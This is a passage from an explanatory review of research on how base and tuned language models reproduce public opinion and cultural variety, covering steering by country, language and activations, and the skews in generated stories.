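Tuning doesn't have to favor consensus questions. Centaur, which was tuned from the same Llama base model on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.5, lower than the ordinary tuned version. It did better where people were more divided, as base models do.

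### Differences between groups

A model could have the right overall distribution and still be wrong about which groups hold which opinions. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested this by measuring how far apart each pair of their six groups was, both in Pew's data and in each model's emulated answers. They used a rank correlation to check whether the model put the 15 pairs in the right order, from most alike to most different, and a ratio to check whether the differences were the right size.

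| | Order of the differences (1 is perfect) | Size of the differences (1 is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.61 to 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.70 |
| Tuned models | 0.35 to 0.59 | 2.01 to 2.24 |

The base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them. Mode collapse alone could produce this exaggeration. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with a statement, the total variation distance between the two parties' answers is 0.2. A model that always agrees when answering as a Democrat and always disagrees when answering as a Republican matches the majority in each party, but it raises the distance to 1.

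The base models may shrink the differences more than the table suggests. They gave about 80 usable answers per question, and two random samples of that size from the same even distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so some of the 70% could be chance. The order of the differences is also less certain than it looks, because the 15 pairs share six groups and so aren't independent, and because the base and tuned versions of the 32B model were almost equal (0.61 and 0.59). Base models were still closer on both measures in all three base-tuned pairs, but neither type gets the differences right.

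Stating percentages doesn't fully solve the problem for tuned models. The five best models in Hu and colleagues' study were all tuned, and all scored lower for specific groups than for the general population. The average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men and women. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop would probably be smaller on other questions.

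Tuning also moves different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that when cultural norms conflicted with personal preferences, tuning made Llama favor preferences more and made DeepSeek and Mistral models follow norms more. The errors a tuned model makes about a group may therefore not appear in tuned models from another family.

### How representative base models are

A base model can be closer to the public than a collapsed tuned model and still match public opinion poorly. An even spread over the options requires no knowledge of the public, yet Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models were closer to the public than an even spread in only 11 of 21 comparisons (three models under seven conditions) when measured by total variation distance. They were closer in 20 of the 21 by Wasserstein distance, which treats errors between neighboring options as smaller. The base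 models often gave an option the wrong share but put the excess on a neighboring one. They had therefore learned something about which end of the scale people favor, but often not the exact percentages.

The base models' success also depended on the group. On total variation distance, all three beat the even spread for Democrats and for very liberal people, but none did for Republicans or very conservative people. This difference need not reflect a liberal lean in the training text, because the even spread was harder to beat for Republicans. They were more evenly divided on these economic questions, so the even spread was much closer to their answers (0.25) than to Democrats' (0.33). The base models' own errors were only slightly larger for Republicans (0.28 to 0.30) than for Democrats (0.24 to 0.26). Claude Opus 4.6's estimates beat the even spread for every group, although they too were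 less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats.

Both kinds of model may also have lost some accuracy because the survey dates from 2019, while their training text runs to 2024 or 2025. Americans' opinions about the economy could have changed in the meantime.

The largest base model in this study has 32 billion parameters. Companies don't release the base versions of their frontier models, so outsiders can't check whether those emulate the public better than these smaller ones, or whether the gap between base and tuned models persists. Scores in Hu and colleagues' study generally rose with size for both types, but faster for tuned models.

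Base models also do better when the prompt contains examples of what a particular person or group thinks. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of three models on tasks such as predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On the World Values Survey, the base version of Gemma 3 12B predicted 42.1% of individual answers correctly and the tuned version 40.4%. The two versions differed more in confidence. The base model typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 22%, while the tuned model gave it less than 2% because it put nearly all the probability on its first choice.

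The same researchers then tuned the base models on many varied answers to the same question instead of one preferred answer. On tasks not seen in training, these tuned models usually matched the base models and sometimes beat them. Gemma's accuracy on the World Values Survey was 42.6%, and the probability it typically gave the real answer rose to about 26%. The loss of disagreement therefore seems to come from what developers currently reward, and they could tune a model without causing that loss.

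## Naming a country or changing the language: the default view and the range behind it

A model with an American default view may set every wedding story in America unless the user names another country. It might still write a convincing story about a Thai wedding if asked. A model's range is the set of cultures whose views and customs it can produce when steered.

Users can steer a model by naming a nationality or by writing in another language. People with access to the model's internals can also change its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

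### Other cultures inside the model

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for cultural knowledge inside three small open models and reported most of their results for a tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break a model's activations into thousands of features, each responding to a narrow range of content. One feature in Gemma responds to olives and olive oil, and is especially active in text about Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

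The researchers took about 200 statements about life in each of 22 countries, roughly half of them written by GPT-4.1, and recorded how strongly each feature responded. They kept the features that gave the most information about which country a statement described, and averaged the activity of these features for each country to make a prototype. They could then score how closely any new text resembled a country:

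similarity = cos(a − μ, p − μ)

Here a is the activity of the chosen features in the text, p is the country's prototype, and μ is the average of all the prototypes. Subtracting μ removes what texts about all the countries have in common, such as references to food.

When Gemma responded to creative-writing prompts that named no country, 33.1% of its texts were closest to the American prototype and 26.9% to the British one. An even split would give each country about 4.5%.

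Gemma appears to encode more about other countries than its lopsided default suggests. A simple classifier given only Gemma's activations could often identify which country a statement came from, even after the researchers had removed the country's name. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 53%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. A perfect score is impossible because some statements, such as "tea is popular", are true of many countries.

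Khanuja and colleagues then strengthened a country's features as the model generated text. They replaced each activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction that separates the target country's prototype from the average of the others, and α sets the strength. They compared this with adding a sentence such as "I am from Thailand" to the prompt.

Across prompts for all 22 countries, the added sentence reduced the American and British shares to 19.8% and 15.5%. In the most even of the steered conditions, they fell to 13.1% and 10.7%. These shares overstate the benefit of steering, because steering boosts the same features that the similarity score measures. The researchers therefore also had two language models judge which of two texts better reflected the target culture. Steered texts beat those written with the added sentence in 48% of comparisons and lost in 24%, with the rest tied. Texts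 written using both methods won 55% of comparisons against those written with the sentence alone.

Even this comparison favors steering somewhat, because the researchers picked a strength for each country at which the steered texts outscored the prompted ones, and the prompt "I am from Thailand" is not an instruction to write about Thailand. Still, the result is good evidence that the model holds more information about many countries than its default output suggests. Steering towards Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost 3, with similar results for South Korea, Mexico and India. Before steering, the texts for these countries had scored below 2 out of 10 for cultural fit.

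For Egypt and Israel, by contrast, steering alone did worse than the added sentence, losing 11 comparisons and winning 5 for Egypt, but the two together beat the sentence alone by 13 to 5. The extra features seem to help only when the country's name is present, and Khanuja and colleagues don't know why.

### Three ways to name a country

A model can know about a country's food and institutions without knowing its people's opinions. Tao and colleagues found early on that naming a country in an English prompt could make GPT models reproduce real differences in survey answers. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way the prompt names the country matters. They gave four large models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 pairings of language and country, such as Arabic with Jordan and English with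 Kenya.

One prompt only translated the question. The other three also added, in the local language, "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan" or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" The researchers measured how far each model's original English answer was from people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the distance for the new answer. A positive number in the table means the prompt brought the model closer to the people it was meant to represent.

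| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How would someone… answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

For three of the four models, asking for a prediction about someone else worked best. This fits the earlier finding that tuned models describe a group's views better than they imitate its members. A user who only mentions being Jordanian therefore gets answers that match Jordanians' views much less closely than the answers a researcher gets by asking about Jordanians directly.

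The original distances were between 0.31 and 0.37, so the best prompt removed only about a fifth of the distance for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. But each model gave only one answer per question. When people split 40/30/20/10 over four options, even the best single answer is 0.27 away from that split, about the average distance that remained for GPT-5.4. The models' guesses may therefore be better than the small gains suggest.

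The prediction prompt produced the largest gains for Jordan in three of the four models, and large gains for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. Britain, Canada and the United States gained the least. GPT-5.4's answers moved only 0.010 closer to British people's, and Qwen's moved away from all three countries' answers. The models' default answers are already close to those of people in these three countries, so any improvement has to come from fine distinctions, which the models handle badly.

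The gains were also concentrated in a few subjects. All four models adjusted well on questions about religion, such as how important God is in people's lives, but did much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Knowing that Jordan is religious can help a model predict many of Jordanians' answers, but not what they think of their courts.

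Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models built for particular languages. The Arabic model Jais moved slightly away from Arab respondents' answers on the prediction prompt (−0.022), while all four large models moved closer. The Russian and Hindi models did better than Jais, but neither beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini. These local models are much smaller, so the comparison doesn't show that training on local text is useless.

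### Everyday choices in twelve cultures

Surveys such as these leave out much of what people call culture. In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) gave six models 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Each question had four reasonable answers, each from a different culture. They rotated the order of the answers.

When the prompt contained no cultural information, the models chose British options 18.2% of the time, American options 17.0%, and Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian options 3.0% each, after adjusting for how often each culture appeared. Choosing equally among the 12 cultures would give each 8.3%.

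The researchers then added a line giving the user's location. The models now chose the option from that location 43% to 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding that the user wanted a "locally appropriate, familiar realistic choice" raised this to between 50% and 66%.

The location line helped least for the cultures that the models rarely chose by default. It raised the rate at which they chose British options by 44 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model, but the gain for Northern Nigeria was only 25 to 37 points. The gains for Ethiopia and Assam, a state in northeastern India, were nearly as low. Even with the stronger prompt, the models chose another culture's option 59% of the time for users in Northern Nigeria, 52% for those in Ethiopia and 45% for those in Assam.

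Arora and colleagues conclude that the location line essentially fails for these cultures. That seems too harsh, since a gain of 25 points or more is large for a single line of text. But they also found that the stronger prompt widened the gap between cultures. All of them gained, but those already well served gained the most. By default, the average selection share of Britain, the United States, South Korea and China was 10 to 12 points higher than that of Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam. With the prompt, it was 15 to 19 points higher.

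The remaining errors could come from a lack of information as well as from what Arora and colleagues describe as resistance, where the model's preference for British and American options seems to override the prompt. If a model has no information about which of four dishes people eat in Kano, even a clear instruction won't enable it to choose the right one.

One test gave the models a short cultural fact about every option, and their choices barely changed. This doesn't rule out missing knowledge as the cause, because the prompt didn't say where the user lived. The models had no reason to prefer the Nigerian option even if they now recognized it. A better test would give the facts and the location together. If the models then chose correctly, the problem would be missing knowledge, and developers could fix some of it by supplying the facts.

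### Changing the language

Most people don't state their nationality when they begin a conversation with a model, so the language they write in is often the only one of the two cues it receives. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that the same model could express different cultural values in Chinese and in English. *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, an undated preliminary draft by Han and Liu, compared this effect with the differences between models. Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to models from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, 300 times each.

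The answers clustered by language more than by model. GPT's answers in Chinese, for instance, were more like DeepSeek's in Chinese than like its own in English. Most questions got nearly the same spread of answers in both languages, and a minority accounted for much of the difference. This may be why *Knowing But Not Doing* found almost no effect of language. It compared models' overall value profiles across languages and got correlations of at least 0.95, but a high overall correlation can hide large changes on a few questions.

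Han and Liu's results show that changing the language changes a model's answers, but they do not show that it brings those answers closer to those of the people who speak the language. When Han and Liu placed models and survey respondents on a common scale, the respondents were clearly separate from every model in all three versions. Each model also answered the traditional and simplified Chinese versions in much the same way, although the traditional version was given to people in Taiwan and the simplified version to people in mainland China, which have very different political systems.

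*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), an earlier study by the same team as *Speak vs. Know*, measured this. It asked eight models to state the percentage for each answer to 144 questions, in English and in the language of the original questionnaire. Matching the language improved alignment in more than 82% of the 240 combinations of eight models, ten countries and three prompt types. The table shows average scores for two of the countries, with 1 being a perfect match.

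| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| The same, with five examples of real answers | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Switching language helped about as much as naming the country, and the two effects were largely additive. The gains were small, around 0.02 to 0.03, and part of them may come from the wording, since the translated prompts used the same text that respondents had read.

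These results seem to conflict with those of Wedgwood and colleagues, who found that language alone had almost no effect. The studies differ in at least two ways that could matter. Liu and colleagues had the models state percentages, which can show slight shifts in emphasis that a single answer can't. They also tested only countries that the World Values Survey had surveyed in one language, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues compared the language-only answers with those of everyone interviewed in that language, in any country.

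### Why language is a poor stand-in for culture

A Kenyan and an American who both write in English give a model the same linguistic cue. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* gives this as one reason for not using language to represent culture. The 2024 paper adds that one culture can use several languages, and that a model may perform poorly in a language because it was trained on too little text in that language, regardless of what it has learned about the speakers.

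Models with better language skills don't reliably match the values of the people who speak the language. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying random people on a topic, then compared the share in favor with real surveys. They deliberately didn't name a country, so a Portuguese prompt could have come from Portugal or Brazil, whose values differ. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched the speakers' values better, but OpenAI's models didn't show this pattern outside English. How consistently a model answered the same question predicted its cultural alignment better than its language skills did. *CultureScope* (2025) similarly found that models' understanding of Spanish and Chinese culture depended on knowledge of the culture, and that knowing the language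 wasn't enough.

Moral judgments show the same weakness. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models judged dilemmas differently in different languages, but their judgments had only sparse and inconsistent links to the values of each language's speakers. The default view can also persist when the prompt is translated. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) tested a system called JEV in English and Arabic. Without a persona, its answers were closer to those of its American personas than to those of its Saudi ones in 15 of 16 set-ups. The exception was an Arabic prompt about how another person would answer, for which its answers fell midway between the two.

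*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separated the two cues by stating the user's country in either English or the local language. Naming the country made all three models' answers substantially more collectivist. Adding the local language made Claude's answers slightly more collectivist but Gemini's less collectivist. A developer who wants a chatbot to suit users in a particular country would therefore do better to name the country than to rely on the language, though using both may help.

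### Moving one value moves another

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) changed models' activations to try to adjust one value while leaving the rest alone, which would be finer control than a prompt gives. They tested this on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They turned the ten survey items behind the map into dilemmas. For example, the question about religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones.

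To find a direction for each axis, they paired each situation with its two opposite choices and averaged the difference in the model's activations. Adding this direction moved the models along the intended axis, but for every unit of that movement, the models also moved 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other axis. A developer who made a model more religious this way would probably also make it less tolerant.

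The two axes are also correlated among people, at 0.474 across countries, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror this relationship. But one axis accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other (0.474²), so many countries are high on one and much lower on the other. Steering along a single direction can't easily match those countries' positions. Adding a prompt about the country reduced the sideways movement from 0.72 to 0.53 in one model.

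The combined method also brought the models closest to the real positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. This is weaker evidence of range than it sounds, because the prompt described the country using its own survey results and the researchers chose the steering strength that brought the model nearest to the country's known position. The method also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test. Gemma's fell from 60.8% to 53.0% in the worst case, and the other two models lost about 2 to 3 points.

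### Tuning a model on a culture's answers

Developers can also tune a model on survey answers from many countries, which changes it permanently. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) did this in *Aligned but Flattened* with six small models and respondents from 14 countries. Each prompt described a person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and the model had to give that person's answer. Tuning raised the models' accuracy by 1.7 to 11.9 percentage points.

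Tuning also made the models' answers for personas from different countries more alike. The researchers measured the average difference between answers given for personas from different cultures, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before tuning and between 0.5 and 10.6 after. The model with the lowest score gave almost the same answers whether the persona was Nigerian, Russian or Bolivian.

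Some loss of variety is reasonable, since a model can't tell apart people who fit the same description, but this doesn't explain all of the tuned models' answers. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models chose "not very much" every time. Across the survey, people used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the tuned models averaged between 1.1 and 1.7.

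The untuned models received the same descriptions and kept more of the differences, though their answers were still less varied than people's. Prompting alone therefore did not have this effect. Tuning also made the models worse at representing some people. For one Nigerian persona, accuracy fell in every model family, dropping from 51.5 to 37.6 in one Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues see this as a danger for underrepresented groups generally, although a single persona is weak evidence for that.

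### Who gets the least from steering

Models usually default to American culture, so Americans rarely need to steer them towards it. For other countries, steering can change a model's answers most where the country differs from that default in a well-known way. Models can predict that Jordanians are more religious than Americans, and steering can bring out details of Thai life that a model would otherwise omit.

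The range is much narrower for everyday life in places such as Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria. Kenya's good results in Wedgwood and colleagues' test are consistent with this, because a model can estimate roughly how religious a country is without being able to describe what its people eat or do for fun. Gains on a survey also tend to look larger for countries that start far from the default, since the model's answers for them have more room to improve.

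A model's wide range for a country may not extend to every group within it. India did well in both Wedgwood and colleagues' survey test and Khanuja and colleagues' writing test, but Assam was among the three worst-served cultures in Arora and colleagues' study. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is loose, but a model could easily do well on India as a whole and poorly on a state with about 2% of its population.

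People who disagree with most of their compatriots may get a worse answer by naming their country than they would have by default. If a secular Jordanian mentions being from Jordan, the model's best prediction is that the user is religious, and a model that has learned the national average more accurately may make this mistake more confidently. Such users would have to state their own views as well as their country.

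## Open-ended writing: how majority cultures are amplified

A model can answer a survey question with percentages, but a story about a wedding has to be about a particular couple. If a user asks for one story about a wedding in India and the couple are Hindu, nothing is wrong, since most Indians are Hindu. A skew shows only when someone repeats the request hundreds of times and counts who appears.

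### Caste and religion in stories about India

Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, did this with GPT-4 Turbo. They asked for 500-word stories about a birth, a wedding or a death ritual in four Indian states: Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Odisha and Rajasthan. Half of the prompts also asked the model to mention the main participants' caste "if and where relevant". Each prompt came in three versions. In the basic version, the researchers sent the same request 100 times without showing the model its earlier stories. In the other two, they included those stories and asked for "another story" or "a different story". They coded all 7,200 stories by hand.

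They sorted the castes into the Indian government's affirmative action categories. Scheduled Castes (which include Dalits), Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes together make up roughly two thirds of the population. The rest belong to the "General" castes, the socially dominant group, which includes Brahmins.

With the basic prompt, General castes were heavily overrepresented relative to their share of each state's population. In birth stories the excess ranged from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh, and in death stories from 23 in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Most wedding stories also featured General-caste couples. Hindus were significantly overrepresented relative to the census in all four states and for all three rituals. Muslims, who are about 14% of Indians, were nearly absent.

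Asking for another birth story to get more variety had mixed effects. General castes fell below their real share in Rajasthan and Odisha but remained 43 points above it in Uttar Pradesh. The religious skew hardly changed except in Odisha, where more stories described tribal rituals. Those stories tended to use the word "tribal" without naming a tribe, and Odisha also had the highest rate of invented caste names (18.2%).

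The prompts didn't specify what should vary, so a new plot about another Hindu family would have met the request. Seth and colleagues deliberately left this open to see what the model would vary without being told. They note that a direct request for a Muslim wedding would get one.

The wedding stories also contained far more marriages between caste groups than occur in reality. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model may pick the bride's and groom's castes independently. If the groups have shares pᵢ, independent picks produce mixed marriages at a rate of Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). With hypothetical shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, that rate would be 64%. The rates in the stories largely fitted the formula. Many Indian families still treat such marriages as taboo, but the stories often presented them as a triumph of acceptance. The model therefore overrepresented dominant groups without reproducing their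 marriage customs, and the stories' portrayal of marriage was closer to the liberal answers that models give in surveys.

### Does the winner take all?

Seth and colleagues conjecture that models have a winner-take-all tendency, in which a group with even a small lead in the training text appears in nearly all the output. They argue that a lack of data can't explain why Muslims almost never appeared, because Wikipedia and similar sources contain plenty of text by and about Indian Muslims.

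However, OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4 Turbo's training data, so the researchers had to infer these shares. The relevant share is also narrower than the one they discuss. A model asked about a wedding in Rajasthan draws mostly on text about weddings in Rajasthan, and English text on that subject could be almost entirely about Hindu weddings, perhaps because so much of it is written for tourists. A model that copied this text faithfully would look just as skewed. We therefore don't know how much the stories differ from the training text, though they clearly differ from the population.

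### One plot for 236 countries

Some skews affect the plot more than the characters. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" and made the same request for 235 other countries. They collected 50 stories per country, 11,800 in total.

In most of the American stories, a woman tired of the big city returns to her small hometown. She learns that people are leaving or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organizes a community event that revives the town, and decides to stay. In the Norwegian stories, a girl, often newly home from the city, meets spirits in the forest and then rallies her village. In one story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old traditions, so the protagonist organizes a festival and teaches everyone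 the dances. Some Indian protagonists leave home for an education, but many return.

The country's name changed the scenery, adding fjords for Norway and olive trees for both Israel and Palestine, but it rarely changed the plot. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that the model learned a plot from American text and applies it to every country, and they compare its stories to Hallmark films, a formulaic American genre. But the stories contain almost no romance and very little serious conflict, which is not typical of American fiction. Training a model to be harmless could produce the same gentle plot, so there is stronger evidence that the stories share a plot than that the plot is American.

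Readers who know a place also notice mistakes in the details. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) first asked 24 people in India what was wrong with stories set in their own regions. One pointed out that a story served khakhra, a ready-to-eat snack from Gujarat, as a freshly cooked breakfast. The researchers grouped such complaints into seven types, then had 108 annotators from 71 regions check 540 stories by six models for these problems.

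The annotators found at least one problem in 88% of the stories, and more than five per story on average. Problems were more common in Indian languages with less text available for training, and in stories set on the outskirts of cities. The 88% includes stories whose only fault was a cliché, a grammar mistake or a plot hole, so fewer than 88% got the culture wrong.

Bhagat and colleagues also turned the marked passages into questions, to test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. On average, the models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages, so they often knew facts that models had got wrong in stories. A question directs the model to the one detail that matters, while a story requires it to produce hundreds of details unprompted. More training text about India might not correct such mistakes if the model already has the information but doesn't use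 it.

### American framings before tuning

All of these stories came from tuned models, so they can't show whether a skew was there before tuning. An older experiment with a base model gives some indication. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2021 test in which GPT-3 summarized short texts whose values differ from those common in the United States. The prompts asked for a summary with either "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") or an instruction to summarize for a second grader.

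| Source text | Summaries | Kept the original values | Example of a summary that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law, which makes gun ownership a privilege subject to public safety | 6 | 4 | Warns of confiscation and "the end of the right to self-defense" |
| Simone de Beauvoir's critique of men who want a woman to resist before she submits | 9 | 3 | States that women find nice men boring |
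| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on Germany's duty to refugees | 20 | 6 | Calls for limits on immigration |

Johnson and colleagues count ten of the Merkel summaries as changing the values and five as nonsensical or irrelevant, though their counts across all categories total 21 for 20 summaries. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO texts preserved the original values better, perhaps because diplomats had already worded those texts so that many countries could agree.

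The clearest case is the firearms summary, which ended with a call for Australians to contact their representatives and have them vote against the bill, as an American gun-rights campaigner might. GPT-3's training included little or no human feedback, so this framing most likely came from its training text, 93% of which was English. The label "TL;DR" may also have contributed, since forum users put it before short and often opinionated summaries.

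The other cases are less clearly American. The call to limit immigration was in German, and many German politicians were saying the same in 2015. GPT-3's output may simply have shifted towards what people often write online about a subject, and many of the people who write about guns in English are American.

Johnson and colleagues chose texts likely to clash with American values and describe their examples as illustrative. They also used a low temperature (0.3), and OpenAI kept updating the model during the tests. The counts therefore don't show how often GPT-3 changed the values of foreign texts in general, but they do suggest that pretraining alone can produce an American slant. The slant was uneven, since most of the firearms summaries kept the law's values.

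### How a lead becomes dominance

Seth and colleagues attribute the winner-take-all pattern to models favoring likely text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they sampled GPT-4 Turbo at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. If the model had given Hindu weddings a probability of 80%, about 80 in 100 stories would have had one. Any amplification must therefore have happened in training. Tuning is the likely cause, since it also narrows survey answers. When Jang and colleagues told a tuned model to choose evenly between options, it picked the same one more than 94% of the time, so an option can dominate even without an initial lead.

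One way tuning could do this is through typicality bias, the tendency of annotators to prefer familiar text. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that annotators favor responses to which a base model gives a higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A simple way to write the resulting reward is

r(y) = q(y) + α log π_base(y)

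where q(y) is the quality of response y, π_base(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the best possible result of tuning, π_base(y) · exp(β r(y)), gives

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β q(y))

Suppose a base model can write only two wedding stories, a Hindu one with a probability of 80% and a Muslim one with a probability of 20%, and the two are equally good. If αβ = 2, the exponent is 3, so the probabilities become 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.2³ = 0.008, which rescale to 98.5% and 1.5%. Sampling from the base model at a temperature of 1/3 would have the same effect.

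When many stories are possible, the result is less certain because the exponent applies to each text, not to each group. If the 80% is spread over four times as many stories as the 20%, every story is equally likely and the split stays at 80/20. The majority gains only if its stories are more predictable, for example because they keep using the same names and rituals. That seems plausible for stock wedding scenes, but Seth and colleagues didn't test it.

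Typicality bias also can't explain why models favor some details that are rare in human writing. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four current models write 20,000 stories from prompts such as "Write a story". More than half of the stories featured a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. The table shows how often three of these words occur per million words of text. Of the four models, only OLMo 3 has public training data.

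| Word | Models' stories | Recent English novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining text | Fiction in OLMo 3's tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The words are more common in the tuning data than in novels, but only 3,053 of the 78,958 tuning stories contain any of the 11. That share is higher in the later stages of tuning, rising from 3.0% of the stories used as demonstrations to 10.9% of those used in reinforcement learning. Repetition in the tuning data may have started the pattern, but something else must have amplified it. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content. Many of the other tuning stories contain one or the other, which would leave Elias and his lighthouse as a safe choice. A culture's customs could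 likewise become more or less common in a model's stories for reasons unrelated to how much people from that culture wrote.

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) gave 20 models lists of overused names to avoid, and the models overused other names instead. Counting the names across all the stories and selecting less common ones worked much better, reducing the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

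### When tuning restores variety

Skobelev and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, isn't inherently biased towards sameness. They measure variety by the probability that two answers to the same prompt match. If people split 60/40 on a question, two of their answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. For a model that splits 90/10, the probability is 0.82. The ratio of the model's probability to the people's is about 1.6. The model's answers are too uniform if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

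Researchers tuned four small models on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Three of the models started out too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. The fourth model started close to 1 and became much too uniform before recovering, so a small amount of tuning can make a model worse.

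When asked to write computer programs, however, two of the four models produced more varied solutions than human programmers did, and tuning them on human solutions brought their variety closer to the human level. Training itself left a model too varied only in an experiment with an artificial language, and only with the smallest training sets.

This result is more encouraging than the flattening that Zhang, Xu and Zhang observed after tuning models on answers from 14 countries. Some of the difference may come from how the studies measured it. Skobelev and colleagues used the model's probability for every option, so a minority view counts even if the model rarely gives it as an answer. Their method also needs many answers from the population the model is meant to represent. To get Indian wedding stories right, a developer would need a large collection of stories by Muslim and Dalit writers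 as well as General-caste Hindus.

### Similar text from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that models resemble one another so closely that people who use different models may still read similar stories. They took 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked a chatbot, and collected 50 responses to each from 25 models. They then converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between these lists, which is 1 when two responses are identical.

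When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's models both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the cause is shared pretraining text, similar tuning or training on other models' output.

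Responses to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor baseline for these scores because any two responses to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models' responses are therefore more alike than the shared request explains, but the difference is much smaller than in the original comparison.

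One comparison also dominates the models' metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that these metaphors formed two visible clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled 2,150 such responses from 43 of the original models and found rivers in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%, along with dozens of rarer comparisons. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team had human answers to compare with the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers, but suspected that most of the submissions were AI-generated.

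One study suggests that models miss much of what people write. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, tested five open models on tasks that included writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted how many human passages had a close match among the models' passages, then repeated the count with a second human sample of the same size in place of the models' passages. At a temperature of 1, the models matched 53% of the human passages on average, while the second human sample matched 89%.

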